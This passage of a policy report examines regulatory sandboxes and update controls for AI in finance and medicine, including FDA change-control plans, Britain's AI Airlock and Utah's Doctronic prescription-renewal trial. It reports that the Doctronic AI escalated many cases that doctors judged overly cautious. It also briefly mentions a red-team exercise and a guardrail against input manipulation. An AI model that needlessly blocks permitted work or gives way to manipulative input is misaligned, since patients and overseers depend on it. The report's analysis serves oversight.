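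A customer can lose no more than the amount committed to a simple investment, but the limits work less well for other products. The A$10,000 limit does not apply to pensions or insurance, and the A$5 million cap counts insurance premiums, which can be far smaller than the losses insured. If a customer pays A$500 for the wrong policy on an AI system's advice and then loses a house that the policy doesn't cover, only the A$500 counts towards the cap.

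The exemption therefore protects customers in other ways. Firms must join the national complaints scheme and arrange compensation, usually through insurance that covers at least A$1 million. They must keep both in place for at least 12 months after the exemption ends, which helps customers who discover a loss late.

The rule on changes is much looser. If the service changes materially, the firm has ten business days to tell its customers and ASIC in writing. A firm could therefore retrain its model, and perhaps replace that version too, before reporting the first change.

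Easy entry did not attract many firms. Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC's regulatory sandbox* summarises an independent review, published in May 2026, which found that 16 firms had previously taken part in a scheme that had been open for more than five years. By comparison, the FCA accepted 50 firms in its first two cohorts. The review also found that 12 of the 16 no longer seemed to be operating, but most start-ups fail, so that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

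The review found that the exposure limits and the list of eligible products were too restrictive for some firms, and that the sandbox had too little connection with ASIC's licensing work to give firms a clear route to a full licence. It recommended more support from ASIC and relief tailored to each firm, which would bring the scheme closer to the British one. In its *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), the Australian government agreed to repeal the current rules so that ASIC can design a more flexible replacement.

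### The cost to regulators

Tailored trials need staff who can design and supervise them. A 2019 report, *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech*, warned that sandboxes can be complex and costly to set up and run. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published it with a working group convened by the United Nations' special advocate for inclusive finance.

The report also concluded that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion, which means giving people access to useful and affordable financial services. A formal sandbox may not be necessary, as the Philippine mobile money pilots of 2004 show, and admission to one may not be enough, since some British firms in a sandbox still could not open bank accounts.

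Trials across several countries are harder still, because a firm has to satisfy every regulator involved and any one of them can delay the trial. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators led by the FCA, invited firms to run trials of this kind. The difficulty matters for AI developers, who often release the same model in dozens of countries at once.

### Why Upstart gave up its protection

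Upstart, an American lending platform, uses an AI model to assess borrowers and price their loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gave Upstart a no-action letter in 2017 and another in 2020. The letter protected Upstart from charges that the model broke fair-lending law. In return, Upstart had to notify the CFPB of any significant change to the model before making it.

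In mid-April 2022 Upstart gave notice that it planned to feed many new variables into its model. The CFPB asked for more time to evaluate them. Upstart then applied to shorten the term of its no-action letter so that it would expire on May 30 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and did so on June 8.

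According to the regulator's order, quoted by Banking Dive, Upstart's no-action letter ended because the company wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes that are not possible" under an appropriate level of review. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) reports a compatible explanation from Upstart, which said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change.

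The letter may also have become less valuable, leaving Upstart less willing to wait for a review. A month earlier, the CFPB had announced that it would put less emphasis on no-action letters and its own sandbox, which it said had proved ineffective.

Upstart's case exposes a serious problem with voluntary trials of learning systems, which is that the firms whose systems change most have the strongest reason to leave. Prior review is a small burden for a firm whose model stays frozen, but a heavy one if the model must adapt quickly to a changing economy. After Upstart left, it could change its model without the CFPB seeing or reviewing the changes first. It might have helped to set a deadline for each review, or to agree in advance which changes needed review.

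A second firm left the CFPB's programmes that month. Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages, asked to end the sandbox approval that protected its product because it wanted to make material changes without CFPB review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). But the CFPB had already told Payactiv that it might lose the approval for wrongly suggesting that the regulator had endorsed it, so Payactiv's stated reason is weaker evidence about the burden of review. The case does show how readily a firm can present permission to test as a mark of quality. British investors also seem to have read such permission that way.

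### AI Live Testing

AI has since become the most common technology among applicants to the FCA's innovation services. It featured in 37% of applications in 2026, up from 31% in 2025, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). In 2025 the FCA also set up a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for firms ready to use AI in live markets. Firms at an earlier stage can use the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox. Advai, an AI testing company, provides technical help.

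The first cohort began in October 2025 with seven firms, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more firms started in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian. Their projects include credit score insights for consumers, support for investment decisions, money-laundering detection, and "agentic payments", in which an AI system acts on the customer's behalf (FCA, 2026). Many participants are large, established companies, whereas start-ups dominated the original sandbox.

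The FCA has not yet published results from these trials. The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, and an evaluation should follow in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026 the FCA published guidance on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws partly on AI Live Testing. The guidance can't serve as an evaluation of the trials, because it also draws on ordinary supervision and other contact with industry. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* refers to failings at more than 200 companies, whereas the two cohorts had 15 places.

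The evaluation will be more useful if it covers systems that change. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents warned that drift can make performance increasingly erratic. They added that many financial firms buy their AI from outside suppliers, some of which update large models continuously without telling the user. A firm in that position could not accept the condition in Upstart's letter, because it would not know about a change in time to give notice.

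## How do medical regulators approve a device that will change?

Upstart and the CFPB had not agreed in advance which changes to the lending model needed a review. American law now lets the makers of medical devices settle that question before a device goes on sale. Together with the device, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and the tests that go with them. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan should contain.

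### Why device law struggles with learning systems

A maker must generally apply to the FDA again whenever a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works for hip implants, which are slow and expensive to redesign, but it works badly for software that a firm can retrain every month. The FDA used to avoid the problem by authorising only frozen algorithms, as Feng, Emerson and Simon explain in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019).

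British law has a similar problem, as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The law relies on a device's intended purpose, meaning the maker's statement of what the device is for. That statement determines whether the product counts as a medical device, which risk class it falls into and how much evidence the maker needs. This approach assumes that the device will keep doing what the statement describes.

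Post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product after it goes on sale, also depends on problems appearing as separate incidents that somebody can notice and report. A model that gets slightly worse every month may never cause an incident that stands out.

A maker may be unsure whether even an obvious improvement to its device requires a new application. Panakeia, a British firm, makes software that analyses images of tissue samples for bowel cancer. It compared two versions and found that the newer one performed better, with the same purpose and risk class. Panakeia concluded that existing rules could cover the update in principle, but the guidance didn't make clear when such a change counts as significant. Makers might therefore delay improvements by reapplying for each one, or treat an important change as minor.

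### The three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed PCCPs in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. A plan has three parts.

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should reach afterward. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. For example, the maker might retrain the model on new data from the same kind of patient, accept images from another make of camera, or improve results for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The device must keep its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software will make the changes.

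For each change, the modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the system, test its performance and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker sets the pass mark beforehand. The protocol also explains how the maker will tell users about an update, watch for harm to particular groups of patients, and return to an earlier version if necessary.

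Under the protocol, the maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent the FDA with a new application, but keeps it on file. The FDA approves the test before anyone knows the result, and normally does not review the result before the update reaches patients. This makes updates much faster, but a badly chosen pass mark could let through several poor versions before the FDA notices.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the maker has to consider the combined effect of the changes as well as each change on its own.

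The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as illegal to sell, and may seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

### A permitted change and a forbidden one

The FDA illustrates the boundary with intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but the model's sensitivity, which is the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

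The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of cases and the margin allows a drop of 2 percentage points. The maker retrains the model, and tests show that it gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects at least 88% of cases. The maker can then release the new version, update the label and inform users without asking the FDA. If the new model also detects 90% of the test cases, the maker needs about 870 recorded episodes of instability to bring the margin of error, at 95% confidence, down to 2 points.

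Now suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to say so on the label. The plan doesn't allow that claim, because it contains no method for testing predictions. The maker must submit a new application, even though the prediction may well be useful. An early warning could lead doctors to treat patients who are still stable. The original tests provided no evidence about what would happen to those patients.

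A maker can also break its plan while making a change the plan lists. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It too must apply again; otherwise, a maker whose update had failed could look for an easier test.

The FDA will consider predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in which the software updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Until then, PCCPs had allowed periodic retraining but not continuous learning.

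Britain is adding PCCPs to its law. According to the MHRA, draft regulations published in 2026 would allow them for devices that need certification from an Approved Body, an outside organisation that assesses devices before sale. The regulations would not allow them for the lowest-risk devices or general laboratory tests, so Panakeia's software would not qualify. The EU's AI Act also has a rule on changes planned in advance.

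### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse device

A maker with a PCCP may release many updates in a row, and the device could get worse over time even if each update passes its test. Drug regulators already know this risk. They sometimes approve a new drug because a trial shows that it is not worse than an existing one by more than a small margin. If each later drug only has to come close to the one before it, quality can decline even though every drug passed, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

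Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for software because firms can change it quickly and easily. They also note that firms sometimes change a product for financial reasons, for example because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

The simulated devices sorted patients into those with a condition and those without. The two measures of performance were sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the device correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the device correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

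In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swapped every time. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

Feng and colleagues tried six approval policies. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version in three of the simulations.

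| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs | Retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve every update | No better than chance | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
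| Compare with every approved version, with rewards for improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

Comparing each update with the latest approved version produced bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. Sensitivity fell by 7.3 percentage points, so the final device would miss about 73 more of every 1,000 people with the condition than the original would.

Comparing each update with the original version prevented this decline, but it failed when the device had improved in the meantime. In the second simulation, the original version had a sensitivity of just 69.7%. Later updates only had to come close to that figure, so the policy approved about 42 of them, including many that were worse than versions already in use. The device finished about 5 points below the level it reached under the stricter policies.

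Those stricter policies require an update to pass a test against every version approved so far. To limit mistaken approvals, the tests share an error allowance, much as repeated analyses of a clinical trial's data do. Each test uses part of the allowance, which the policy recovers after a fixed period. The policy with rewards also restores some of the allowance when an update proves clearly better than the previous best.

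This protection delays improvements. When the maker only retrained the same model on more data, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 95%. But average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 82.5% under the strict policies and 92.2% when every update went through. Freezing the device was much worse than either, though the gap was larger than usual because the first model had learned from only about 20 patients.

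The FDA's intensive-care example compares the retrained model with the original device. That should prevent a long decline below the original standard, but it would allow a later version to lose improvements made since. Makers can also seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a PCCP, the FDA requires them to compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application, that version can serve as the standard for others, so small changes could still add up from one device to the next.

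These simulations mostly assumed a stable patient population, which is a more serious limitation. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which which version was better kept changing. The updates were worse on average but looked better at certain moments, and one of the strict policies approved some of them. Under that policy, average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a frozen device. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the guarantee against too many errors holds only if the data follow the same pattern throughout. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover drift, which is one of the main reasons to update a device.

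Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a full review by human experts every couple of years. That seems sensible when the patient population is changing, since experts can check whether the old test data still resemble current patients.

### Assessing the firm as well as the product

From 2017 to 2022, the FDA also assessed firms that make medical software, in a pilot called Pre-Cert (short for precertification). Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Fitbit. The FDA looked at how each firm developed, tested and maintained its software, and at its record on matters such as patient safety and cybersecurity. Under the plan, a firm with high standards would face a shorter review for its products, or none for some low-risk ones. In return, it would monitor how they performed in use and share the data.

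This approach is attractive for learning systems because an assessment of a firm doesn't go out of date whenever the firm retrains a model. But a good firm can still release a bad update, and the FDA would have depended on data from real use to find it, after patients had already been exposed.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that it could not run such a scheme unless Congress changed the law. It had also been able to try the approach on only a few products, too few to show whether the approach kept patients safe.

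Three months later, Congress authorised PCCPs, which apply to specific changes to a specific device. The FDA still assesses the maker to some extent, because the maker carries out the tests itself. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's manufacturing and quality controls break the rules.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The MHRA runs a regulatory sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. According to the MHRA, 51 developers applied, about three quarters of them small or very small firms, and seven were accepted.

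Four of the seven took part only in simulation, which meant a workshop where regulators, clinicians, patients and developers discussed how a product might behave. The other three also ran their software for about five months. What the MHRA calls real-world testing used past or synthetic data and stayed separate from decisions about patients' care. The Airlock therefore put hardly anyone at risk, unlike Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, but it could not show whether the products made patients healthier.

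The Airlock did produce some useful evidence on how AI systems behave outside the laboratory. One of the three products, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. This is clerical work, but a language model can add a diagnosis that the doctor never made. In real-world testing, about 39% of notes produced without active guardrails (software that checks or restricts the output) showed some sign of going beyond the product's intended purpose, compared with 20% of notes produced with them.

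The developer tested two guardrails. One removed invented content and worked both in controlled tests and under real-world conditions. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the system through its input. It greatly reduced out-of-scope content in controlled tests but had no significant effect under real-world conditions, because the real users weren't trying to manipulate the system. A developer who had relied on simulated attacks would have thought the second guardrail far more useful than it was. These results come from a single product, but they suggest that a disclaimer saying "this is not a diagnosis" would do little, since it doesn't change what the model writes.

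A product can also move beyond its original purpose as it gains features that seem harmless on their own. Numan, a weight-loss company, brought a conversational assistant to the workshops. Participants saw general advice on diet and exercise as wellbeing support, but they were more inclined to call the assistant a medical device when it combined test results, a memory of the user's history and advice about a particular condition. This resembles bio-creep, but the device's function changes rather than its accuracy. The MHRA recommends that makers periodically review all the features together.

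### When people stop checking

Many makers of medical AI rely on a clinician to check the output. The Airlock's participants doubted that this protection stays as strong over time. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 under real-world conditions, so roughly one in 90 of the items checked was wrong. A clinician who finds dozens of correct items in a row may begin to skim.

Suppose a system makes 11 errors in every 1,000 statements and the doctor catches 90% of them. About one error per 1,000 statements then reaches the patient's record. If the doctor grows used to the system and catches only half, between five and six errors get through, a fivefold increase that a test of the software would not detect.

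The Airlock did not measure a decline like this. The finding rests on the judgement of workshop participants, so the size of the effect is unknown. In MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants suggested tracking how much time clinicians spend on each review and how often they give feedback. These signals are hard to interpret, because clinicians may also spend less time on reviews when the drafts get better. Planting known errors in a training exercise and counting how many the clinicians find would be more informative.

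A maker may also want to reduce human oversight of its device. DeepX, whose software assesses skin lesions for signs of cancer, explored whether a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could let it remove clinicians' confirmation in stages. Doing so could raise the risk to patients even if the model stayed the same. Participants thought that reducing oversight was likely to be a significant change, but it was still unclear how regulators should classify it. A similar question remained open after the FCA's trials of robo-advice.

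Human checking is not a perfect standard either. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee this themselves. The MHRA's advisers and workshop participants favoured considering the severity of errors as well as their number, since a wrong dose is more serious than a misspelt street name.

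### Which changes matter to patients?

A PCCP needs thresholds for when an update can go ahead. The MHRA found in all three areas it studied that a statistically significant change may not matter clinically. With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a note-taking system's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 98.8%, a comparison of a million outputs from each version would easily detect the fall, but few patients would notice it.

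Rare diseases pose the opposite problem. Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye disease, and each hospital sees few such patients. If a similar tool was right for 36 of 40 patients before an update and 30 of 40 afterwards, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, even though a drop from 90% to 75% could matter a great deal. The maker therefore has to decide in advance how large a decline would harm patients, then check whether it has enough data to detect a decline that large.

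Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. DeepX had too little British data on darker skin to be confident that its software worked equally well for everyone. It asked whether a PCCP could allow retraining on foreign or synthetic data to correct a known gap. Participants supported the idea in principle but warned that synthetic data could amplify existing bias.

The most detailed plan in the Airlock came from NHS England, for a tool that uses a language model to summarise patient records. It covers changes to the tool's instructions, its reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring system. A change goes ahead only if it passes on the same measures that the NHS monitors in daily use, such as the rate of invented content. Post-market surveillance is therefore part of approving each update.

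Participants in MHRA's workshop thought that switching to a different version of the underlying model would usually be too large a change for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). That is a problem for device makers that buy their models from suppliers, as many financial firms do, because the supplier may update the model without warning. A contract that keeps the old version available would help, since the maker could test the new one before switching.

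Workshop participants also strongly agreed that regulators should consider cumulative change. Several small updates might each be insignificant but together create, in effect, a new product. Feng and colleagues' simulations support this concern. Participants did not settle how much cumulative change should trigger a new assessment.

### The next phase

An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the Airlock's second phase and found that participants were largely satisfied. The technical experts thought testing should last 6 to 12 months, and the most consistent request was for clearer guidance from the MHRA. Satisfaction is weak evidence about whether the sandbox made devices safer, which the tests were not designed to measure.

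The third phase began in April 2026 with three years of government funding. The MHRA plans to focus on turning the findings into guidance and regulation, and to test harder problems in more depth. Its priorities will also depend on the recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what treatments to use, opened a separate Airlock for AI in mental health. The medical charity Wellcome is funding it. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the two agencies want to work out what evidence such products need and which safeguards are proportionate.

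The same announcement cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have sought help with their mental health or wellbeing from an AI chatbot. The law may treat only some of these chatbots as medical devices. A sandbox can limit how many people try the products inside it, but it doesn't limit the use of general chatbots that people already turn to for the same purpose.

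## What happened when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah began letting residents renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company. The state planned for doctors eventually to stop checking every renewal. Britain's AI Airlock, by contrast, kept its software away from decisions about patients.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company to relax a state rule for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, and each agreement covers one company and one product. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. Under a law the legislature amended in 2026, the office must report its findings to legislators before 30 November each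 year.

### What the state gave up

The two agencies and Doctronic signed the 12-month contract in October 2025. The published version, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its title.

The Division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Most of these terms resemble the FCA's no-enforcement letters more than a waiver.

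Patients kept every legal remedy they had before, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two agencies that arise from the trial. But in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) dated 6 May, the AI office noted that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so the cap was $200 for nearly everyone. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals.

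Utah now tells the public that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Yet Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that at the end of August, four researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

The office also stresses that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal so that somebody is accountable, but the Division has promised not to discipline a doctor who only supplies the name. A patient could still sue, though Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, found the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries, TechTarget reports.

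In return, Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report any adverse outcomes it learns of, but it isn't required to look for them. It can't mention the agreement in its advertising without permission, which is a sensible condition given how Payactiv used its sandbox approval. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

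### What the AI can renew

The contract includes a list of 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. The AI can renew only drugs on this list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

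The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, the system approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

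### The three phases

Reports of the trial differ on how much doctors check. The terms the parties signed are in Part 3C of the contract's Schedule B, which contains Doctronic's safety plan.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

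*Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions* gave the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each category of medicine. The signed contract sets the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. The office later changed the rule so that each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

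The second disagreement is about how many cases are checked in phase two. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10%. Schedule B requires doctors to check all of them, and sampling doesn't start until phase three.

If phase one produced no unsafe renewals, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of unsafe renewals at 1.2%, and the bound would fall to 0.24% if there were none among all 1,250 patients. A system that made one unsafe renewal per 1,000 patients would still have about a 29% chance of completing both phases without one.

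Phase one gathers this evidence with little harm, as the FCA's supervised robo-advice trials did. In phase two, the doctor may find a bad renewal only after the patient has started taking the pills. Phase three checks only a sample of renewals, so it would miss most rare mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and two are unsafe. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 19%.

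Counting by group was an improvement. Under the original rule, if one request in 50 had been for a blood thinner, the AI could have left phase one after doctors had checked about five blood thinner renewals. Doctors must now check 250 of them.

A bigger gap in the original contract is that it lists measures to track, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also doesn't cap the number of patients in phase three. The office can end the trial at any time, but the contract specifies no result that would require it to.

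### The first five months

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals (91%) and asked for more information on the rest. A second doctor reviewed those and agreed with the AI on about four, leaving about two that neither doctor accepted. At least one doctor therefore agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered about 19 of the 28 escalations (69%) appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

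Doctronic has publicly described the 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors. That description is generous because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it.

The AI office told the medical licensing board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The published figures can't confirm this, because they include no second opinion on the undisputed cases, but they give some reason to doubt it. If the first doctor's objections had been random differences of opinion, a second doctor would have objected to about 9% of the same renewals. The second doctor upheld about a third of the objections, so many probably had some substance, unless the first doctor's opinion influenced the second's.

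The sample was also small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review, but according to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it rather than an official auditor.

Nonalgorithmic reports less favorable figures for January to September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The 72% must therefore describe a narrower set of cases, perhaps only those that reached a decision. Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, that is more than 2%, well above the 1.2% that a clean phase one would have supported.

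Doctronic reports no adverse events, although some renewals were flagged. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the trial, says the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most.

The same update mentions a red-team exercise in which outside testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits would stop anyone from obtaining controlled substances. That may well be right for now, since the drugs on the list are not the obvious ones people would cheat to get. The office would need to revisit its judgement if Doctronic were allowed to add other drugs it wants to include, such as the GLP-1 drugs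 for diabetes.

At that stage, the office had only anecdotes about the benefits. Some users liked being able to get a renewal at any hour or in another language.

### What the reviewers couldn't see

A high agreement rate between the AI and the reviewing doctors doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and neither the patient nor the pharmacy record mentioned it, the AI and both doctors could wrongly agree to renew the prescription. The researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made a similar point about escalation: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

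In its May memorandum, the AI office considered addressing this problem by requiring either access to the patient's health record or a free video appointment with a doctor before any AI renewal. It preferred to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients declined them, because it worried that a requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It also pointed out that humans renew many prescriptions with little information. Pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill from their own records, and in busy practices a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at any of them.

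This is a reasonable argument, though the memorandum acknowledges its weak point, which is that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. The office also argued, less convincingly, that a strict requirement would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests to be used safely. The memorandum itself proposes blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for those on three blood thinners.

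The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and has since removed it and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Clinicians had reviewed the list before the launch and taken several drugs off it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns about flecainide and the blood thinners after the service had started.

### The medical board objects

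Under Schedule B, the medical board was to receive the results of the trial. But on 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and recommended immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without that judgement may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

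The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the trial already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting.

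The reply was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the objection to the later phases, when the AI would renew prescriptions and doctors would check them afterwards, if at all. The American College of Physicians accepted that doctors were reviewing renewals for the time being. It was concerned about any move to let the AI approve them without a doctor reviewing them first.

The board and the office also disagreed about what to compare the AI with. The board compared it with a doctor who reassesses the patient, and the office with a hurried doctor clearing a queue. The trial could have had independent doctors judge a sample of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's, without knowing which were which. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 13 flagged renewals is a lot.

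The board's letter changed how the office works, though the trial continued. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five specialists overseeing the trial included no doctors. The office has since set up a working group with the board and an advisory network that includes clinicians. It also recruited Mello, who had criticised the contract, and asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

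### Can Doctronic change the system?

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many of its escalations overly cautious. Adjusting the AI in response to those doctors' judgments would make it a learning system.

The contract seems to allow it. Schedule B provides for "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols", along with regular updates to the safety parameters. Changes to the plan need the office's written approval, but these updates are already part of it. Nothing requires Doctronic to number its versions, tell the office before changing one, or restart the count of 250 afterwards. A predetermined change control plan for a medical device would have to describe the change and specify how to test it.

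The published results describe the cautious version of the system. Suppose the company loosened it until it approved a third of the cases it now escalates. If those were exactly the escalations that doctors had called overly cautious, about nine more patients in every 100 would get a quick renewal and nobody would be worse off. If the system picked at random, about six of those nine would be cases that a doctor ought to have seen. With the two that both reviewers already rejected, that would make about eight questionable renewals per 100 requests instead of two. This overstates the harm, because some of the six would have received their drug from a doctor anyway, but the office could learn very little about the new version from the 91% figure.

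Doctronic has a financial reason to escalate fewer cases, although the office maintains that companies in its trials gain nothing by doing so. Every escalated case takes up a doctor's time, and Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit but only $4 for a renewal. The company may also have good medical reasons for approving more, but the office should want to see the new version tested on the old cases first.

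### After the first year

The 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. The service had gone live in January, so patients could use it for less than ten months of the first year. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's current guidance allows two, and neither is automatic.

It is not clear whether the state granted an extension. Nonalgorithmic's account of 19 November doesn't mention one, but it describes the service as still open to patients, which suggests that the state did. There is also no sign that phase two began. The trial was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, although the company expected to move on soon. If only renewals the AI completed count towards the new thresholds, no more than two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September.

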